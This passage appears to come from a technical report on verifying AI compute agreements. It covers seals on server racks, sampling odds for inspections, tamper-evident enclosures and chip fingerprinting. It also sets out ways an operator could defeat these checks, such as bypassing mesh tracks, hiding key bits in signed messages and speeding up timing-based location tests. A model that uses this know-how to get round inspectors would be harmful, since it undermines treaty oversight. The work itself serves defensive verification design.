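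Many failures also don't require a technician. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) attributes 78% of the interruptions in a job on about 32,000 chips to hardware, and memory faults caused 22.9%. But *Leto* (2026) explains that a chip can keep working after some memory errors. In the two reports it cites, restarting training on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures at the Chinese company ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 chips.

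An inspector would have to fit a new single-use seal after each repair, about eight times a day in the 2% case, so inspectors would have to work at the site permanently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, as the draft treaty notes, so a site of this size might justify the expense. With electronic seals, staff could open and close the racks themselves, and software could compare the seals' logs with the operator's repair records.

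Sealing cages instead of racks would be much cheaper. The table below assumes 20 racks to a cage, 3,000 repairs a year and, as in the earlier example, a seal that loses one light pulse in a billion.

| | One seal per rack | One seal per cage |
|---|---|---|
| Seals | 1,389 | 70 |
| EOSS chains | 44 | 3 |
| Price of the seals | $4.2 million | $210,000 |
| Battery changes a year | 695 | 35 |
| False openings a year | 350 | 18 |
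| Repair openings per seal a year | 2.2 | 43 |
| Chips to recount after an unexplained opening | 72 | 1,440 |

With cage seals, each repair gives staff access to 20 times as many chips as with rack seals. A technician who enters to replace one chip could also remove another from the next rack, and the log would show only one declared opening. Cage seals would therefore need cameras inside the cages. Rack seals do not protect the open rack during a repair either, but the inspector has to account for only its 72 chips.

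The operator could reduce openings by repairing the servers in each cage during one declared period a week. That would limit the site to 3,640 cage openings a year, however many servers failed. Failed servers would stand idle for a few days, so the operator would need more spare capacity.

### Checking a sample of racks

Inspectors can read every electronic seal remotely, but someone still has to visit the racks to check that the loops are in the right place and the panels are intact. At an assumed five minutes per rack, checking all 1,389 racks would take about 116 hours, and checking a random sample of 200 would take about 17 hours.

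Suppose the operator has tampered with some of the racks. The inspectors' chance of catching at least one is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − s × n/N)^d,

where N is the number of racks, n the number that inspectors check, d the number with defeated seals or walls, and s the chance that a check recognises a defeated one. The approximation treats the racks as independent, which makes little difference here.

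If 10 of 1,389 racks have been tampered with and inspectors check 200, n/N is 0.144. If every check is reliable, s is 1 and P is 1 − 0.856^10, or about 79%. If half the defeated seals pass inspection, s is 0.5 and P falls to 1 − 0.928^10, or about 53%.

For a 95% chance of finding a defeated seal, inspectors would have to check about 360 racks if they recognised every defeated seal they examined, and about 720 if they missed half of them. If they recognised only one in ten, checking every rack would still give only a 65% chance. Better training or a better seal would then help far more than a larger sample.

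In practice, s is likely to be lower than in a published test. Cankaya points out that attackers can test their methods in secret on a copy of the installation, then use only those that work reliably. An operator would choose the attack that inspectors are least likely to notice.

Sampling is also much less likely to catch small violations. If the operator tampers with only one rack, a sample of 200 has a 14% chance of including it, and that rack could hold several times the computing power at which the draft treaty's controls begin. Repeated visits help if the damage remains visible. Four visits a year, with a new random sample each time, would have about a 46% chance of including the rack.

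These chances may still be high enough to deter a violation. In the model Cankaya uses, cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. That loss has to be about 1.3 times the expected gain at a 79% chance of detection, 1.9 times at 53%, and about seven times at 14%.

The model assumes that detection leads to consequences. Cankaya warns that an operator could dismiss anomalies as malfunctions, while treating every fault as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. Inspectors and operators would therefore need to test the seals together beforehand, to learn what accidental damage looks like, and agree on what to do after a doubtful result. They would usually start by counting the chips in the rack, but a count would not show whether somebody had borrowed and returned them.

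### What a reporting seal could leak

An operator may fear that inspectors' seals will be used to spy on the equipment they are meant to protect. The servers hold customers' data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and a seal made by a rival state would sit beside them for years. Even a seal with no hidden functions would report sensitive information, since the times of openings show how often hardware fails, and temperature readings could indicate how hard the chips are working.

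Limiting how much data the seals can send helps protect against the theft of large files. If each of 1,389 seals sent two 100-byte messages a day, the site would send out about 278 kilobytes a day. At that rate, smuggling out a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take almost 10,000 years. But a 32-byte encryption key would fit in a single message.

Baker and colleagues suggest several safeguards for monitoring devices. Both sides would agree on a simple, open design. The operator would scan the devices and take a random sample apart. The operator could also limit how much data the devices send and what the data contain, in many cases by keeping the devices off the internet. This would make it hard for a device to send data to the inspectorate, and hard for the inspectorate to sabotage the site by sending commands to many devices at once.

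If a seal is kept disconnected, inspectors learn of an opening only at their next visit. As a compromise, Cankaya proposes that sensors monitoring the servers for suspicious radio or sound signals send inspectors nothing except an alarm when they detect a violation. A seal could do the same and keep its full log for inspectors to read on site, where the operator's staff could accompany them, as in nuclear arms control.

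A seal that raised an alarm at every opening would alert the inspectorate to every repair. A small on-site computer that both sides had examined could instead compare the openings with the declared repair times and raise an alarm only if they did not match.

An alarm-only seal would also have to send regular "all is well" messages, as RMSA does, and a seal rigged to leak data could hide it in them. A digital signature looks like a string of random digits, so the operator could not easily tell whether a few of those digits carried part of a key.

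The inspectorate could avoid this by fixing the messages in advance. Before installation, it would load the seal with a random code for each day and give the operator a hash of each code, a short fingerprint that cannot be used to work out the code. The seal would send one code a day. The operator could check it against the hash and block anything else, so the message could not contain information that the seal had collected since installation. If somebody opened the loop, the seal would erase its remaining codes and stop sending messages. The inspectorate would have to reload the codes after every opening, so this design would suit stored chips and switched-off racks better than racks that staff open for repairs.

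## Sealed enclosures around servers and chips

A rack seal records every opening, but a technician who opens a rack for a declared repair can reach all 72 chips inside. Some proposals therefore put a closed cover around a server, a circuit board or a single chip, so that staff could change cables and power supplies without exposing the chips.

A cover would also protect electronics that report what a chip computes, which a rack seal cannot show. Without a cover, an operator could open these electronics, steal their signing key and forge the reports.

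### Repair, replacement and cooling

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares enclosures around anything from one chip to an entire data centre. Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they do not have to fit closely around a particular chip. But they contain more parts that can fail, and for security Petrie and Aarne would prefer an enclosure that nobody can open once it is closed.

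The table uses the replacement rate of 0.45% a year from the American supercomputing centre.

| Enclosure | Chips inside | Chance that at least one chip fails in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Single chip | 1 | 2% |
| Server | 8 | 17% |
| Rack | 72 | 80% |

Replacing the whole enclosure after one failure would mean losing eight chips worth $240,000 for a server, or 72 chips worth $2.2 million for a rack. Petrie and Aarne suggest installing spare chips inside the enclosure instead, as makers of solid-state drives do with memory. Four spares would add 5.6% to the cost of a rack's chips and leave only about a 3% chance of the rack running short within five years. Petrie and Aarne guess that operators would ordinarily find an increase of 1–2% a significant burden but might accept 5% to satisfy regulations.

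Spares work best where all the chips connect through central switches. In the grid layout of Google's AI chips, one failed chip complicates the routing for its neighbours. Spares would also run out quickly at IBM's failure rate. If 2% of servers failed each month, the nine servers in a rack would have about 11 failures in five years. An enclosure would then have to leave the least reliable parts outside.

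Cooling limits the design of smaller covers. An Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, and if the cover lies between the chip and its cooler, all of that heat has to pass through it. The temperature difference across a layer is

ΔT = Pd / (kA),

where P is the heat flow, d the thickness, k the thermal conductivity and A the area. For a plastic film 0.1 mm thick over an assumed 16 square centimetres, with k at 0.2 watts per metre per degree, ΔT is 375 °C, far more than a chip could survive. The same thickness of silicon would add only about half a degree.

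An enclosure that contains the cooler avoids this problem but must let the heat out. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a barrier of metal foam, which leaves no straight path for a tool, with radio measurements to check that nobody has changed its shape. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second liquid at the wall.

### Sensing meshes

A sensing mesh, like the wired foil in the EOSS housing, is a pattern of thin conductive tracks that covers the inside of an enclosure. Electronics inside detect when a drill cuts a track or a tool connects two of them.

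*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, by Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, explains how track width determines the smallest hole that the mesh is certain to detect. The hole must span the full width of a track wherever the drill lands. In a single layer with gaps as wide as the tracks, the hole must be three track widths across. A second layer that covers the gaps reduces this to two. The card payment industry requires tracks about 0.15 mm wide, so a two-layer mesh of that kind should detect any hole of 0.3 mm or more.

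Manufacturers have used meshes for decades in hardware security modules, where banks and other companies keep encryption keys. The tracks on the most sensitive layer of IBM's module were at most 0.3 mm apart, while the tracks and gaps in HP's were 1 mm wide. With HP's dimensions, a hole nearly 3 mm wide could pass through a single layer without severing a track. Both modules were among those with the highest physical security ratings under FIPS 140-2, an American standard, so a rating alone is a poor guide to how fine a mesh is.

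Both modules, like EOSS, monitor themselves continuously and erase their keys after a breach, so they need battery power from the factory onwards. Heat and vibration in transit can cause false alarms, so suppliers typically send such modules by priority shipping in insulated boxes with gel packs. IBM specified its module for use only between 10 and 35 °C.

### A cover without a battery

Immler and colleagues built a mesh cover that needs no battery, using the ordinary process for making flexible circuit boards. Their test cover measured 14 by 14 cm. A circuit beneath it checks for cuts and short circuits and measures the capacitance between the mesh's tracks, which is the charge they hold at a given voltage. Small manufacturing differences give every cover its own set of capacitance values, from which the circuit calculates a secret key.

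Engineers call a structure used this way a physically unclonable function (PUF). It is hard to copy because it is random, like the solder smears in a metal cap seal.

At the factory, the circuit derives the key for the first time, stores data for correcting later measurement errors, and discards the key. Each time the system starts, the circuit tests the mesh, measures the capacitances again, and uses the correction data to recover the key, with which it can decrypt the data the system needs. If someone has drilled through the cover, the capacitances have changed and the circuit can no longer recover the key. The key does not exist while the power is off, so nothing has to erase it then. The circuit continues to monitor the cover while the system runs.

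The team measured 115 covers, carried out example attacks and tested environmental effects. It concluded that the results supported the design. But it considered only holes of at least 0.3 mm, arguing that an attacker would need several such holes, or one of 3–6 mm, to do anything useful to the chips underneath. It also left out removing the whole cover, which it judged impractical because of the damage this would cause. The team aimed for security comparable to level 3 of FIPS 140-2, the second-highest level.

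A cover without a battery also gives an intruder more time, because nobody monitors it while the system is off. An operator could take it to a laboratory and study it for months. Petrie and Aarne point out that the key protects an AI chip from misuse only if it unlocks something the chip cannot work without, such as its firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware. An employee of the manufacturer who leaked one copy of the firmware could make all the covers useless for this purpose.

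### Listening for echoes in the mesh

A monitor that tests only whether current flows through a security mesh can miss an intruder who solders a fine bypass wire around a section of track before cutting it. *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2026) presents a more sensitive monitor built from standard components that cost less than €10.

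Time domain reflectometry sends a sharp electrical pulse along a track and records the echoes. Part of the pulse bounces back wherever the track's electrical properties change, for example at a joint or where a probe touches the metal. Echoes from farther away arrive later, so together they form a fingerprint of the mesh. The circuit has a time resolution better than 200 picoseconds, 25 times finer than in earlier work. A pulse travels about 3 cm along a circuit board in that time, and the echo has to travel back, so the monitor can separate features about 1.5 cm apart.

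Götte and Scheuermann tested several kinds of advanced attack, including touching the mesh with an oscilloscope probe and soldering tiny wires to it. A simple classifier detected all of them. The mesh can be an ordinary printed circuit board, which is much easier to obtain than the special materials in commercial modules. In March 2026 the journal published the accompanying research materials and certified them as functional, so other teams can try to repeat the results.

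Monitors for 100,000 chips would cost about €1 million at €10 each, which is negligible compared with the $3 billion price of the chips. False alarms could cost far more. Assuming each monitor gave one false alarm every ten years, the site would have about 27 false alarms a day. If each one permanently disabled a $30,000 chip, the operator would lose $300 million of chips a year.

### The flexHEG enclosure

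The most detailed proposal for enclosing AI chips is Petrie and Aarne's flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. It combines a secure enclosure with a "guarantee processor", a small computer that monitors how the chip is used. For example, the processor could check that a training run stayed below an agreed size and sign a certificate without revealing the developer's data. The enclosure would stop anyone from tampering with the processor or its measurements.

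The type of enclosure depends on what the agreement has to achieve. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough to verify past use, because inspectors can find the damage later. To guarantee future use, the enclosure must also disable the chip during an attack, before the intruder can bypass the processor.

Petrie and Aarne list several ways to permanently disable a chip. A charged capacitor, which could be added to existing hardware, could send a destructive voltage through the chip. Thousands of tiny one-way switches inside the chip could also make it inoperable, but the manufacturer would have to design them in. A more experimental method would ignite a thin layer of reactive material on the chip's surface.

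The July 2024 *flex HEGs memo* predicted that a concerted effort could produce convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wrote that there was a prototype that measured a chip's power use, but that the tamper-evident enclosure was still future work. They estimated that adapting existing methods would take 2–10 person-years and that the results could be ready for use in 1–3 years. They proposed starting with seals, locks and cameras, and having outside specialists attack the result.

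*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, April 2026) still listed enclosures for AI chips among proposed solutions. TamperSec, a company that develops such enclosures, advertised for engineers to design sensor layers in a notice that jonathan h posted on the forum LessWrong. The notice described the product's purpose but gave no test results.

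The closest commercial product comes from AMD. Sugue (2026), in *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*, reported in November that AMD would bond a second piece of silicon, fitted with sensors, over the entire back of a chip. If someone tampers with this layer or removes it, the chip will not start. Silicon conducts heat well, so the chip is easier to cool through this layer than through a plastic mesh. But AMD expects the first samples only in the second half of 2027 and production in the first half of 2028.

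AMD designed these chips for defence equipment, infrastructure and financial technology. The fastest performs up to 369 trillion simple operations a second, less than a fifth as many as the H100. The chips show that a manufacturer is willing to build in protection, but AMD would have to adapt the design for a large AI chip and separately protect the board around it.

### Recognising a chip by its own variations

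An enclosure or a location check is of little use if the operator can substitute a different chip. A built-in secret key can identify an AI chip, but someone with advanced laboratory equipment might extract the key and put it in a decoy. Researchers have therefore looked for differences between the chips themselves. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) used small speed differences between the processing units of graphics chips to distinguish devices of the same model through a web browser.

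*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) applies the idea to AI chips. Its program makes the many processors on a chip race to increase a shared counter. Tiny differences between chips affect the order in which the processors reach the counter, and the resulting sequence of numbers serves as a fingerprint. The inspectorate sends a random number, or seed, that sets how long each processor waits before joining the race. Each seed produces a different fingerprint, so the operator cannot simply resend an old one.

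Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 chips from a cloud provider and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. They used eight of every ten runs as references and tried to match the other two. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised the accuracy to 100%.

With so few chips, even the perfect score is consistent with an error rate of up to 1.5%, which would produce 1,500 wrong answers in a single check of 100,000 chips. A larger population would also contain more chips that resemble one another. Tee and Happel had also not established whether the fingerprints stay stable as chips age, travel and change temperature.

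Timing is a harder problem if the inspectorate also wants to know where the chip is. The method relies on a fast reply to show that the chip is nearby, but the program takes about 2.9 seconds. An operator who made it run 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal at the speed of light to reach a chip 4,300 km further away and return. A 5% gain would let the operator hide the chip anywhere on Earth. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an operator might optimise the program or run the chip above its normal speed.

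A chip's fingerprint identifies only the chip, much as scratches identify a metal cap seal. The inspectorate can use it to confirm, even from another continent, that the chip is the one it registered. The fingerprint does not show whether somebody has moved the chip to another server, soldered a probe to its board or connected it to a forbidden network, because none of these changes the relative speeds of its processors. Immler's cover has its random pattern in the barrier itself, so an intruder who drills through it damages the pattern.

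### Covers against a state

Petrie and Aarne wrote that states could probably compromise even the best current enclosures, although the public literature suggests that doing so is very difficult. They could not estimate how much an attack would cost per device.

That cost matters because an enclosure only has to make breaking in more expensive than obtaining a chip without one. Suppose defeating one enclosure costs $1 million. That is far more than a single chip is worth, but it comes to $125,000 per chip for a server with eight chips and about $13,900 per chip for a rack of 72, less than half the price of an H100. If most of the money goes into finding the method, the cost could also fall sharply after the first success, as it did for the seals in the Los Alamos tests.

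In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues also consider tamper resistance and tamper evidence very difficult to achieve against a state willing to spend heavily. They discuss packaging that reveals tampering, for example with a physical unclonable function (PUF). They also discuss having inspectors examine an installation and then monitor it with cameras and electromagnetic or acoustic sensors, though the sensors can have weaknesses of their own.

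A sealed enclosure can protect a chip from later tampering, but it cannot show whether the chip was altered before it was sealed. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to inspect them all without destroying the chip. Inspectors also cannot take apart a sample of chips and assume that the rest are the same, because nobody can prove that two such chips are identical. Sampling is still useful if a violation would require many altered chips, but it is much less useful if a single altered device would let an intruder into a whole protected group.

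For this reason, the Oxford report recommends either building the critical chips cooperatively or keeping the most advanced chips outside the part of the system that both sides must trust. Inspectors can reliably image simpler chips with larger features. One of Petrie and Aarne's designs takes the second approach. It places the guarantee processor on the only path for data into and out of the AI chip, so that it can monitor the traffic without relying on the AI chip's own reports.

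Frequent checks can make an attack harder. Harack and colleagues suggest that protected devices answer a cryptographic challenge every few seconds, which would expose an operator who took one to a laboratory. The check fails if the operator has already copied the device's key, and an operator could declare a repair to explain why a device had stopped responding. Petrie and Aarne expect that tampering with a large share of a data centre's chips would be hard to hide, especially if inspectors combined several kinds of protection.

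Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that records a hash of all data entering and leaving the data centre. Auditors could later ask the operator to produce the data behind any hash. Optical splitters let each side check the other's equipment. They avoid relying on any one processor that both sides trust, citing a survey by Ilhan and colleagues that found no single technique for checking chip design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. The device makes it harder to smuggle out the results of a secret training run, but it does not directly prevent the run. It also depends on physical monitoring of the whole building to ensure that no data leave by another route.
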